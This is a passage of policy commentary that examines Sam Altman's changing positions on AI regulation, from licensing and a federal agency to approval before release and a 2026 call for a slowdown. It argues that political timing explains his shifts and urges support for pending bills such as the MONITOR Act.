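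Altman may have genuinely changed his mind, and his comments at TED are the best evidence that he did. He also kept defending an agency for at least a year after the hearing, when he could have dropped the idea. But learning how government works is a reason to design an agency differently, and it doesn't obviously lead to the view that approval before release would be a disaster. OpenAI's models had also become more capable in the meantime, and Altman had said that licences would be needed if that happened.

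Politics better explains the timing of Altman's shifts. He supported an agency when Democrats held the Senate and the White House, and opposed prior approval when a Republican administration wanted to remove obstacles to AI. He joined the call for a slowdown in September 2026, after Amodei had already done so and after a summer of incidents that included OpenAI's own break-in at Hugging Face. Those incidents may also have alarmed him, and it is difficult to tell from outside how much he was responding to them and how much to public opinion.

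The record does support the view that OpenAI's commitment to binding rules was weak from the start. In its written testimony in 2023, the company asked for "licensing or registration", and Altman went further only when Graham and Kennedy pressed him. OpenAI later declined to support SB 1047, a bill that would have placed real burdens on it. Its position in late 2026 is stronger than anything it said in 2025, but VandeHei and Allen noted that eleven weeks after the September appeal there were still no new laws and no real enforcement. Altman could easily show that he is serious this time by supporting any of the three bills now before Congress, particularly the MONITOR Act, which would require the approval before release that he was urging Congress to reject in June.
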